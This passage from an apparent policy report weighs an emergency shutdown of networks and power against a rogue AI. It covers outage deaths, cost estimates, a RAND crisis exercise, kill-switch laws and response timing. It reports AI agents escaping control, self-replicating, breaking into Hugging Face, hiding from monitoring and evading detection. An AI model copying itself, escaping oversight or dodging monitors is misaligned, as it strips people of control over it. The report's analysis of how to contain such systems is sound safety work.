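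The order of failures is convincing because the first few steps match what happened in New York, Texas and Spain. The speed of the later failures is a matter of judgement. Puerto Rico's health system was badly damaged for months but kept partly working, with generators, fuel and staff arriving from the mainland. In the German scenario, the affected areas could also get help from unaffected states. A national shutdown would remove that help.

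### Food after a year without industry

Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modelled what would happen to harvests if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure. They fitted a statistical model to present-day yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat in places that use different amounts of fertiliser, pesticide, machinery and irrigation, then reduced those inputs. In the model's first year, when farmers were rationing their remaining stocks, yields fell by 15 to 37 per cent depending on the crop, and once the stocks ran out they fell by 35 to 48 per cent. Parts of Europe and the Americas lost up to 75 per cent. Most African countries lost much less because their farmers use less of these inputs now.

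Halving the harvest wouldn't necessarily starve half the world, since people feed much of the grain to animals or turn it into fuel. David Denkenberger and colleagues have argued that everyone could still eat after a global loss of industry if countries had planned ahead, planted more land and wasted less food. The model also leaves out food transport. Without diesel, people in cities could go hungry while grain sat in silos. These studies assume damage lasting a year or more, so they apply to a shutdown only if people couldn't restart the grid or didn't dare to.

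### The claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die

The claim that a year-long blackout would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans goes back to a novel, though people who warn about electromagnetic pulses often attribute it to the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study the threat. At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described an advance copy of William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which about nine-tenths of the population is dead after a year, and asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, whether that was realistic. Graham said there was no experience of such a loss, but that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

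The commission's 2008 report on infrastructure says only that "many people may ultimately die". Graham and Peter Pry, the commission's former chief of staff, later repeated the 90 per cent figure in testimony to Congress, which made it look official, but no published calculation supports it.

Graham's reasoning has some merit, since the United States had about 31 million people in 1860, when most of them lived off the land. But they did not have modern seed or last year's harvest in silos. The country now grows more than 400 million tonnes of maize and wheat a year. Even if that fell by three-quarters, to about 100 million tonnes, it would exceed the roughly 75 million tonnes that 340 million people need for a bare diet. The death toll would depend on whether anyone could harvest the grain and get it to cities, and on how many people had already died from dirty water and lack of medicine.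 Nobody has modelled these factors well. Tens of millions of deaths are conceivable in a blackout that lasted a year with no repairs and no foreign help. Deaths would reach 90 per cent of the population only if almost every attempt to adapt failed as well.

### Results by length of outage

In the table, "observed" includes excess-death estimates, which compare recorded deaths with a calculated baseline. The rates per million use the population of the whole area, including people who kept their power.

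| Place | What failed, and for how long | Result | Deaths per million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | Power, about 10 hours | 167 excess deaths (28 to 300) | 4 | Observed |
| Australia, 2025 | Emergency calls on one network, about 14 hours | 3 deaths linked to failed calls | Under 1 | Observed; cause uncertain |
| New York, 2003 | Power, about a day | About 90 excess deaths | 11 | Observed |
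| Texas, 2021 | Power, 42 hours on average; water for many | 702 excess deaths (426 to 978) | 24 | Observed, in severe cold |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Power, water and phones, weeks to months | 2,975 excess deaths (2,658 to 3,290) | 900 | Observed, after a hurricane |
| Several German states | Power, two weeks or more | Medical care collapses within about a week | No estimate | Modelled (scenario) |
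| Whole world | Electricity and industry, a year or more | Main crop yields fall by 15 to 37%, then 35 to 48% | No estimate | Modelled (statistical) |
| United States | Power, a year | Up to 90% of people die | 900,000 | Neither; an informal judgement |

Longer outages killed more people in the observed cases, but not at an accelerating rate. Puerto Rico's 900 deaths per million were spread over more than five months, or between five and six per million a day, which is lower than the daily rate in New York. Power came back gradually, and ships and aircraft kept bringing supplies. The German scenario implies that the death rate would climb steeply once fuel and medicines ran out. If it did, that would be in a place that nobody outside could reach or resupply, and none of the places in these studies was that isolated.

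## The economic cost of shutting down

A shutdown also costs people income, and published estimates of the loss from a single event can differ by a factor of ten or more. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. Some include only the revenue lost by phone and internet companies, while others add losses at the shops and factories that depend on those companies, or even damage from a storm that struck at the same time.

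### Putting a price on a day offline

The best-known method for estimating this cost starts from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, multiplies GDP by the fraction of the year that the internet was off and by the internet's share of the economy. West then adds 1.54 times the result for knock-on losses. For a week without internet in the United States, with a GDP of $18.4 trillion and an internet share of 6 per cent, the direct loss is about $21 billion and the total about $54 billion.

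The knock-on figure is the weakest part of West's estimates. It comes from a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere, and those other workers would not all stop producing as soon as the internet was shut down. But West considers the estimates conservative because they leave out lost tax revenue, lower productivity among other workers and damage to investors' confidence.

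NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* lets anyone apply this method online to get what NetBlocks calls "rough estimates". For the G20 group of large economies, the tool raises the internet's share of the economy by 10 per cent for every year since the original figures came out. At that rate, a share of 6 per cent would pass 15 per cent within ten years, whether or not the economy had changed that much.

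The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit that promotes internet access, instead uses data on past shutdowns, elections and conflicts to estimate how much a day offline lowers output. In its worked example, a ten-day total shutdown of India costs $83 million. With the same GDP figure, West's share for India (5.6 per cent) would give a direct loss of $15.6 billion, nearly 190 times as much. The $83 million estimate is hard to believe for a total shutdown. The method's data include regional shutdowns and blocks on single services, which barely affect national output.

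Trade bodies also survey their members about losses. In Iran International's *Internet Sales Tumble By Half In Iran By Government Disrupting Access*, a union official says about half of internet providers lost over $1,400 a day during an earlier disruption, and a fifth lost $2,800 to $14,000. Such surveys can include losses that a formula misses. However, the worst-hit firms have the most reason to respond, and some of the sales they lost may have gone to other firms.

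### Egypt, and a rich country

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown cost $18 million a day, or $90 million over five days. The blocked services made up 3 to 4 per cent of Egypt's economy, according to the Associated Press's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The estimate leaves out losses in online shopping, tourism and call centres, according to CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services*.

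No rich, highly connected country has shut down its whole internet, so the cost can only be estimated. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, puts the average loss at $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate, a country of 60 million with a GDP of $45,000 per person would lose about $141 million a day, or 1.9 per cent of its daily output. West's figures for the United States imply a loss of about 15 per cent of daily output once knock-on losses are included.

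### Iran's daily losses in 2026

In January 2026, Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the daily loss from the internet shutdown at 5 trillion rials for the core of the digital economy and 50 trillion for the wider economy. Iran has more than one exchange rate, so news outlets converted these figures differently. CE Report's *Iran’s economy faces massive losses amid prolonged internet shutdown* gives $3.5 million and $34.5 million, while Baghishov's (2026) *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts* gives $5 million and $50 million.

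By April, Hashemi's figure usually appeared as about $35.7 million. The National Iranian American Council (NIAC, 2026) calls this "direct losses alone", but Hashemi's January breakdown already included effects beyond the digital core. That month Afshin Kolahi, a Chamber of Commerce official, estimated $30 million to $40 million in direct losses and $70 million to $80 million in total, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*.

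The National (2026) reports two more estimates, one from NetBlocks and a much lower one from a deputy minister, Ehsan Chitsaz. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) calculates the cost as 4 per cent of a daily GDP of $1,016 million.

| Estimate | Dollars a day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hashemi | 3.5 to 5 million | Core of the digital economy |
| Chitsaz | Up to 4.3 million | Not specified |
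| Hashemi | 34.5 to 50 million | The wider economy |
| NetBlocks | 37 million | Direct losses |
| ASL19 | 41 million | The digital economy's whole output |
| Kolahi | 30 to 40 million | Direct losses |
| Kolahi | 70 to 80 million | Direct and indirect losses |

Several estimates fall between $30 million and $41 million, but they don't confirm one another. NetBlocks and ASL19 both multiply GDP by a digital share, and ASL19 says it is unclear how the ministry calculated its figure. The results also depend heavily on the share used. Sinaiee (2026) puts the share at 5 to 6 per cent in *Iran's digital economy battered by prolonged blackout*, and using 6 per cent would raise ASL19's result to $61 million.

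### Separating the shutdown from the war

Iran's economy was already in trouble. NIAC reports that the rial had lost about 40 per cent of its value since June 2025 and that food prices had risen 72 per cent in a year. After the war began in late February, air strikes hit important industries and the United States blockaded Iranian ports, according to the Associated Press's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026).

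The January shutdown is therefore better evidence, although protests and a violent crackdown must also have kept people from trading. The head of a union of online businesses says in Iran International's *Iran online sales fall 80% during internet shutdown, union head says* (2026) that many members' sales had fallen "by up to 80%". NIAC later wrote that online sales as a whole had collapsed by 80 per cent, which treats the largest falls as the average. The Tehran Chamber of Commerce reported falls in revenue of 50 to 90 per cent, according to Iran International. The chamber estimated that at least 500,000 shops sold through Instagram and supported about a million jobs.

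Job losses are harder to attribute. In RFE/RL's *Women Bear The Brunt Of Iran's Internet Blackout*, a deputy labour minister says the war had eliminated a million jobs. HRANA's *Post-War Unemployment* puts the number at about 135,000, with at least 191,000 claims for unemployment insurance. Neither figure separates jobs lost to the shutdown from jobs lost to the fighting. The insurance claims also miss most people who worked online, since only about 3 per cent of Iran's two to three million digital workers were insured, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* (2026). Kolahi warned that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses could lose their jobs.

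Business owners' accounts show how hard it is to separate the shutdown's effects from those of the war. The owner of an embroidery workshop that went from 37 employees to five blamed the shutdown. A Tehran clothing seller said the country's job losses were "mainly because of the digital siege, not the bombs". But air strikes had also taken his website offline for several days by damaging the data centre that hosted it, according to ThePrint's *Iran’s 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026). Gulf News' *Internet blackout, sanctions and wartime disruption are crippling firms across sectors* describes factories that laid off hundreds of workers while strikes and port restrictions were disrupting raw material supplies. The shutdown clearly wiped out the income of many people who sold through foreign apps, but nobody has measured how many of Iran's job losses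 it caused.

### What customers lose when the power fails

Economists often measure the cost of blackouts using the value of lost load, which is what customers lose for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity they don't receive. One MWh is roughly what 800 American homes use in an hour. The *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), by the consultancy Brattle, asked Texan households what they would pay to avoid various outages, and businesses what those outages would cost them. The last column below multiplies Brattle's values by the length of the outage.

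| Length of outage | Loss per MWh | Total loss for each megawatt cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $35,685 | $35,685 |
| 2 hours | $21,326 | $42,652 |
| 4 hours | $13,340 | $53,360 |
| 8 hours | $10,435 | $83,480 |
| 16 hours | $13,581 | $217,296 |

Much of the loss comes at the start of an outage, when machines stop and people abandon what they are doing, so the average loss per MWh falls at first. It rises again between 8 and 16 hours, entirely because of businesses. Small businesses gave the highest values, about $239,000 per MWh for a 16-hour outage compared with $1,091 for households, because they use little electricity relative to what they would lose. Only about 3 per cent of households in the competitive parts of the Texas market completed the survey, and those who did may care more than most about outages.

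Golding, Kumar and Mertens (2021), in *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, instead used GDP, electricity consumption and prices to value a lost MWh at $6,733 for firms and $117.60 for households. The Texas grid fell short by about 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, or 987,000 MWh, so they estimated a loss of $4.3 billion. Their household value looks far too low for a disaster. A home that normally draws 1.5 kilowatts would have lost about $7 in a 42-hour outage, less than the value of the food in its fridge. Brattle's 16-hour value would raise the total to $13.4 billion.

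Golding and colleagues also cite early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the freeze and outage together. The Perryman Group (2021), a Texas consultancy, combined property damage with knock-on effects and estimated $86 billion to $129 billion in lost output over time. These totals include damage from the cold, so they overstate what the same power cut would cost in mild weather. The $4.3 billion figure leaves out most physical damage, including damage the outage itself caused.

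### A worked example for a large economy

Take a country about the size of the United States and assume that:

- it produces $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day, with no difference between weekdays and weekends;
- it uses 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 11 million MWh a day;
- everyone loses service at once, without warning, and nobody is exempt;
- the power stays on during the internet shutdown, while the blackout cuts off everyone, including those with generators.

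The table applies the published rates to this country. The last column simply multiplies the first day by seven.

| What fails | Rate | One day | Seven times one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Deloitte: 1.9% of output | $1.6 billion | $11 billion |
| Internet | West: 6% of output, direct loss only | $4.9 billion | $35 billion |
| Internet | West: 6% of output plus knock-on losses | $12.5 billion | $88 billion |
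| Electricity | Golding and colleagues: $4,357 per MWh on average | $48 billion | $334 billion |
| Electricity | Brattle: $13,581 per MWh | $149 billion | $1,042 billion |

The highest estimate of a blackout's cost exceeds the value of everything the country produces in a day. It could still be right, because a blackout can also spoil food, break equipment and make homes uncomfortable. But it relies on extrapolating Brattle's survey results beyond the 16 hours that respondents considered.

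### Why a week isn't seven separate days

Independent Persian reports NetBlocks' estimate of $3.287 billion for Iran's 88-day shutdown. The total is 88 times NetBlocks' daily figure of $37.35 million, so it doesn't account for any change in the daily cost as the shutdown went on.

In a short shutdown, people postpone much of their spending. Someone who can't order shoes on Monday can order them on Tuesday, and a factory can catch up with overtime. Deloitte says its estimates may therefore be too high for very short shutdowns, while long or repeated ones are likely to do much more damage.

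As days pass, shops run out of stock and can't reorder, and factories run out of parts. Customers with money in the bank can't pay. Iranian payment volumes fell by 50 to 90 per cent during the January shutdown, according to bne IntelliNews. Businesses still owe wages, taxes and loan repayments while their sales are down, and those that go bankrupt don't reopen when the internet returns. Businesses that survive may have lost their customers. After service returned in May, a technology influencer in Isfahan told the Associated Press that he had lost much of the audience he had spent years building.

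People also adapt, which can reduce the daily loss. ThePrint reports that more than nine million people joined one state-linked Iranian messaging app in two months and many companies moved to domestic services. Adapting would be harder if the domestic network were off too.

In the worked example, if losing the internet stops 15 per cent of output on the first day, as West's figures imply, and people later make up half of the lost output, a one-day shutdown causes a lasting loss of about $6 billion. If the share of output stopped then rises by five percentage points a day, reaching 45 per cent on the seventh, and people make up only a quarter of the week's losses, a week-long shutdown costs about $130 billion, or 21 times as much.

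Suppose an electricity shutdown stops 70 per cent of economic output on the first day, and people later make up a quarter of what was lost. The day then costs $43 billion. Over a week, if an average of 85 per cent of output stops and people make up a tenth of the loss, the cost is about $440 billion, ten times as much. The multiple is smaller because a blackout stops most work immediately, and output can't fall by more than 100 per cent. All of these percentages are guesses, and the totals leave out physical damage and anything lost after service returns.

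### If every country shut down at once

Iran's losses would have been larger without its domestic network and the exemptions described earlier. ASL19 says the government kept approved users online partly to keep international finance and important industries working. But Mehdi Omidvar of Iran's Guilds Chamber pointed out that sellers with internet access can't serve customers who are offline. A government trying to contain an AI might have to refuse all such exemptions.

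The world outside Iran, Egypt and Texas also kept working. Foreign factories kept producing, banks elsewhere could move money, and insurers could pay Texan claims with money from elsewhere. In a global shutdown, a country would lose its suppliers abroad as well as its own services. A factory with power and staff might have to stop because nobody could order a part, pay for it or book a ship to carry it. The formulas based on one country's digital share don't include this loss.

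Some national losses are gains for another country. NIAC reports that Iranian saffron exporters lost contact with foreign buyers while rival producers, including some in Afghanistan, reportedly registered Iranian varieties under their own brands. A sale that moves from Iran to Afghanistan costs the world as a whole little. If Afghan growers were offline too, the buyer would have to wait or go without.

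## Who could give the order, and what crisis exercises show

Someone would have to accept losses like these on behalf of a whole country, probably before knowing for certain what had gone wrong. In spring 2025, RAND began running exercises to see how American officials might handle such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Its co-authors include Michael Vermeer, who studied the options for a global shutdown.

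### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The four runs had 50 players in total: seven current or former senior US officials, ten other current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, while 11 of the 12 players in the third were analysts, most of them junior.

Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a security crisis. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

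In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving cars, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

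The players' choices in the first turn depended mostly on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they would want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so acting on a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

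Players thought some measures were worth taking no matter who was responsible for the attack. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Because they were unsure about further attacks, they were also more willing to take aggressive preventive steps, even disruptive ones.

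### What the players wanted to switch off

In every run, players wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure before the attack reached it. They doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk and had no list of what to disconnect, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which covers much of the economy. When they asked how much their emergency measures would harm the public, nobody could tell them.

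In the second turn, the players discussed ways of attacking the AI, from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches built into machines, in case the AI had taken over the software. Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would use to coordinate these measures.

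Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others thought this would wreck equipment that people needed to end the crisis.

### What a two-hour exercise can show

An exercise like this is good at exposing missing preparations, such as when experienced officials ask for a list of systems to disconnect and nobody has one. Finding a gap like that doesn't require a large sample.

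The game can't show whether a shutdown would work, because nothing in it calculated what the players' decisions would do to the AI. It also can't predict what a real president would choose. The players had nothing to lose by recommending a drastic step. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs, and they report the themes their notetakers recorded but not how many players favoured each measure.

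The players also learned in the second turn that an AI was responsible, so they didn't have to answer the hardest question themselves. A week is a plausible time for working that out, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. But even an AI whose attempts to copy itself usually failed could spread a long way in a week.

### Existing powers over networks and electricity

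The United States and Britain already have laws that let their governments interfere with networks and power supplies in an emergency. None of the laws in the table mentions AI.

| Law | What it allows | When | Difficulty with a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Communications Act 1934, section 706 (wires) | The president can close or take over wired communications facilities | The president proclaims a war or threat of war | An AI with no state behind it may not count |
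| US Communications Act 1934, section 706 (radio) | The president can close radio stations and some other transmitters | War, disaster or another national emergency | It leaves cables alone |
| US Federal Power Act, section 215A | The energy secretary can order emergency measures on the grid for 15 days at a time | The president declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack | The measures must protect or restore the grid's reliability |
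| UK Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Ministers can have the regulator, Ofcom, suspend or restrict a provider's services | Ministers reasonably believe that public safety, public health or national security requires it | Ofcom must direct each provider |
| UK Energy Act 1976 | Ministers can restrict the supply and use of electricity | An actual or threatened emergency affects fuel or electricity supplies | An AI that leaves power supplies alone may not qualify |
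| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004, part 2 | Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations | An emergency threatens serious damage and existing laws may not be enough | Regulations lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them |

The American power over wired networks dates from January 1942, when Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers the internet. The power over the grid dates from 2015 and covers cyberattacks, but it requires a "malicious act", and a company could argue that an AI pursuing a badly chosen goal has no malice. A bigger obstacle is that the law is meant to protect the grid. It would probably allow an order to disconnect a data centre from which an AI was attacking the grid, but blacking out a region to stop an AI from computing would do the opposite of what Congress intended.

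British ministers have more legal freedom to act, because they can suspend a network for public safety even when there is nothing like a war. The Civil Contingencies Act could give them many of the powers they still lack, though ministers did not use its emergency powers even during the covid pandemic. In both countries, a government acting quickly would be stretching laws meant for other emergencies, and companies that doubted an order was legal would have reason to wait for a court ruling.

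### Proposed powers to shut down AI

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill in Congress that would let the government order AI systems switched off, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

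The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a loss of control, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, as well as an AI sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through behaviour its developer did not intend.

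An order would cover the developer's own service but not a copy running on somebody else's computer. The bill gives no new power over network or electricity companies. It also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't apply. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the bill fits this case poorly.

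British proposals went further, because they covered whole data centres. In June, MPs debated an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed with cross-party support. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) could give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel to the government and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report what had happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening.

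The amendment was not added to the bill. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government rejected the idea within days, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model was still available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

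Ministers preferred other controls, and on 19 October they tabled their own amendment on AI and cyber security. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats. The amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). These are mainly powers to investigate, but a separate part of the bill would let ministers give regulated companies directions for national security. In February a Liberal Democrat MP proposed that these directions should explicitly include disabling hardware and software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026).

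### Who would have to cooperate

A government can shut down its own computer systems, but for almost everything else it needs the companies that run the equipment. RAND's players noted that most AI experts work for private companies and that the government can't see what an AI is doing on a private network unless the owner shares the information. Many robots and vehicles come from foreign manufacturers, which may be the only ones able to switch them off remotely.

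Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he understood the British government's decision, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). He thinks a switch held by one country can't work unless AI providers and the operators of the infrastructure behind them cooperate. This is a particular problem for Britain because it depends on American and Chinese models.

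The government's objection is strong against a plan to block British users from a foreign model. It is weaker against a power to shut down data centres, because some copies of a spreading AI could be running in Britain, and no other government could lawfully send engineers into a British building. If every country refused to prepare because its own shutdown would not be enough, countries would have no way to act together. Players in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI.

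Before an emergency, governments could also decide who gives the order, who takes over if that person is unreachable, which sites to disconnect first and which to spare, how engineers can tell a real order from a forged one, and who compensates the companies. Texas has already begun writing disconnection rules for large data centres, though only for power shortages. Legal authority would not guarantee obedience. In 1945, Hitler's own officials obstructed his demolition order. Engineers would therefore need to hear the reasons for a plan well before anyone asked them to carry it out.

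### Why officials might wait too long

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argues that people with the power to shut down a dangerous AI would probably put it off. He compares the decision with two disasters. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite explicit warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. As Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, the mayor resisted ordering everyone out until the day before it arrived, which was too late for more than 70,000 people. In both cases, officials would have had to accept certain disruption to avoid a danger that was only predicted.

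In an AI shutdown, the customers, shareholders and employees who would lose money know who they are and can complain. Everyone else avoids some unknown chance of a disaster. If the shutdown works, the disaster never happens, and critics can call the order an overreaction. Waiting for one more piece of evidence therefore always seems reasonable, and the delays add up until someone has to decide in a rush.

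Newman's main example is OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and then gave in to pressure to take him back. A reader objected that the board failed because it never gave a convincing reason, and that people would accept a shutdown if they heard a good one. The objection is fair, but a good reason may be hard to produce in time. In tests of Anthropic's monitoring described by Axios, the monitor caught only eight of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 of them every time.

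Newman picked cases in which delay ended badly. Ireland's health service decided in a little over two hours to cut off its whole network, and RAND's players also leaned towards drastic action. But the ransomware in Ireland was already scrambling files, and RAND's players had been told of 26 deaths. OpenAI's staff had only an ambiguous alert on 27 June, and they let the test continue. Hesitation seems most likely when an AI has started to spread but hasn't visibly hurt anyone, which is also when a shutdown would do the most good.

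To counter this, Newman would give the decision to an independent body, modeled on the range safety officer who decides when to destroy a rocket that has gone wrong. The body would rehearse the procedure and have written criteria for acting, which would have to include how much harm to accept. Newman also wants businesses to know in advance that any advanced AI could be switched off, so that they don't use one for anything critical. Even with these measures, Newman considers shutdown an "extremely questionable safety plan".

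### Abuse, false alarms and sabotage

These remedies would make a shutdown easier to order, including for a government that wanted one for reasons other than stopping a rogue AI. Egypt and Iran disconnected their people during protests, and the officials who controlled the networks decided what counted as an emergency. In two of the four runs, RAND's players raised civil-rights concerns about building shutdown switches into large numbers of connected products. In Britain, Smith objects that the government introduced its October amendment so late that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine such broad powers.

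The American bill defines loss of control to include an AI's pursuit of any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could cover a minor fault as well as an escape. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk fines of up to $20 million a day. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. An administration could use these rules to punish an AI company it disliked, although it would have to keep its order proportionate and explain it to Congress.

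False alarms would be a problem even for an honest government. If a warning system triggered a needless shutdown on one day in a thousand, the country would have one about every three years. Rehearsals can also cause false alarms. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones, and reconnecting a country after a mistaken shutdown could take much longer.

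A hostile government could also deliberately cause a false alarm by disguising a cyberattack as the work of a rogue AI, so that its target would shut down its own networks. RAND's players worried about the reverse, mistaking a rogue AI for China. A government that stole the credentials for sending shutdown orders could send one itself. Requiring several people in different places to confirm an order would make both attacks harder, but it would also slow down a real response.

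Time limits are a simpler protection against abuse, since a government has to justify each renewal. But American grid orders last up to 15 days and British emergency regulations up to 30, while Ireland's health service took more than four months to recover from the 2021 ransomware attack. If a government was still looking for copies of an AI when its order expired, it would have to persuade people to accept a longer shutdown after they had already lived through weeks of it.

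## When a shutdown would do more good than harm

A government with the legal power to order a shutdown would still have to judge whether it could act in time and whether the shutdown would save more people than it killed. Whether it could act in time would depend on how long it took to notice a problem (detection), work out that an AI was responsible and where it was running (attribution), decide what to do, and carry out the decision.

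### Adding up the delays

If the number of copies doubles every *D* hours and the whole response takes *T* hours, one copy becomes 2^(*T*/*D*) copies before the shutdown. An hour saved on any of the four delays has the same effect, so the longest delay is usually where the most time can be saved.

The table adds up the delays for an AI in one data centre, on many rented servers, and on machines worldwide. Most of the times come from events and exercises described earlier. The last row gives the doubling time at which one copy would become 1,000 before the cut.

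| Delay | One data centre | Many rented servers | Machines worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 minutes (OpenAI, September 2026) | 2 days (Hugging Face) | 1 day (a guess) |
| Attribution | 3 minutes (OpenAI, September 2026) | 7 days (OpenAI, July 2026) | 7 days (RAND's exercise) |
| Decision | 30 minutes (OpenAI's limit) | 2 hours (Irish health service) | 7 days (a guess) |
| Execution | 35 seconds (Control Room) | 5 hours (Irish health service) | 1 day (DNS shutdown) |
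| Total | 49 minutes | 9 days 7 hours | 16 days |
| Doubling time for 1,000 copies | 5 minutes | 22 hours | 38 hours |

Palisade measured how often models succeeded in copying themselves or other models. The number of copies would double in about two hours at a success rate of 33 per cent and ten hours at 6 per cent. People could stop either AI in one data centre before it had made more than a copy or two. In the other two cases, both would pass 1,000 copies well before the shutdown if they could find enough machines.

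Air and colleagues similarly compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy took with the ten days that organisations typically need to detect an intruder. Defenders might detect a fast-spreading AI sooner than that, because they could look for unusual chip use, new model servers and network scanning. But the agents transferred files in several ways and set up each copy differently, so there was no single pattern to look for.

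### Which delay matters most

In one data centre, detection matters most because the other three delays add up to little more than half an hour, while OpenAI has taken from 15 minutes to 54 days to recognise a problem. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company did not by default monitor models undergoing evaluation. It also reports that Anthropic discovered one unauthorised escape when the model emailed a researcher.

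When an AI is spread across rented servers, tracing it takes up most of the time. A cloud company can close an account quickly once it knows which one. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI took about a week to realise they were its own, according to Stimson (2026), in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The law did not force OpenAI to come forward. Booth explains that California and New York require companies to disclose an AI incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

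If attribution took one day instead of seven, the response would take just over three days. An AI with a 6 per cent success rate would then have about 250 copies at the time of the shutdown, instead of several million. An AI with a 33 per cent success rate would still have copied itself onto nearly every machine it could reach.

An AI is easier to notice when it is running worldwide. If 100 sites work independently and each has an even chance of detecting an intruder within ten days, the chance that at least one notices within a day is 99.9 per cent. Recognising that scattered break-ins are the work of one AI would take longer. But deciding on a shutdown is probably the hardest part, because many governments have to agree and the shutdown is complete only when the last one acts. If 20 governments each have a 90 per cent chance of acting within a day, the chance that they all do is only 12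 per cent.

By then the copies may have run out of suitable machines. Further delay would add few copies, but it would give the existing ones more time to hide or do damage.

### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher's framework divides responses into three classes. Class 0 covers measures up to closing a single facility, Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, and Class 2 shuts it down widely. Each class contains different measures for accidental incidents and for adversarial ones, in which an AI resists human control.

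| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that need a person's approval |
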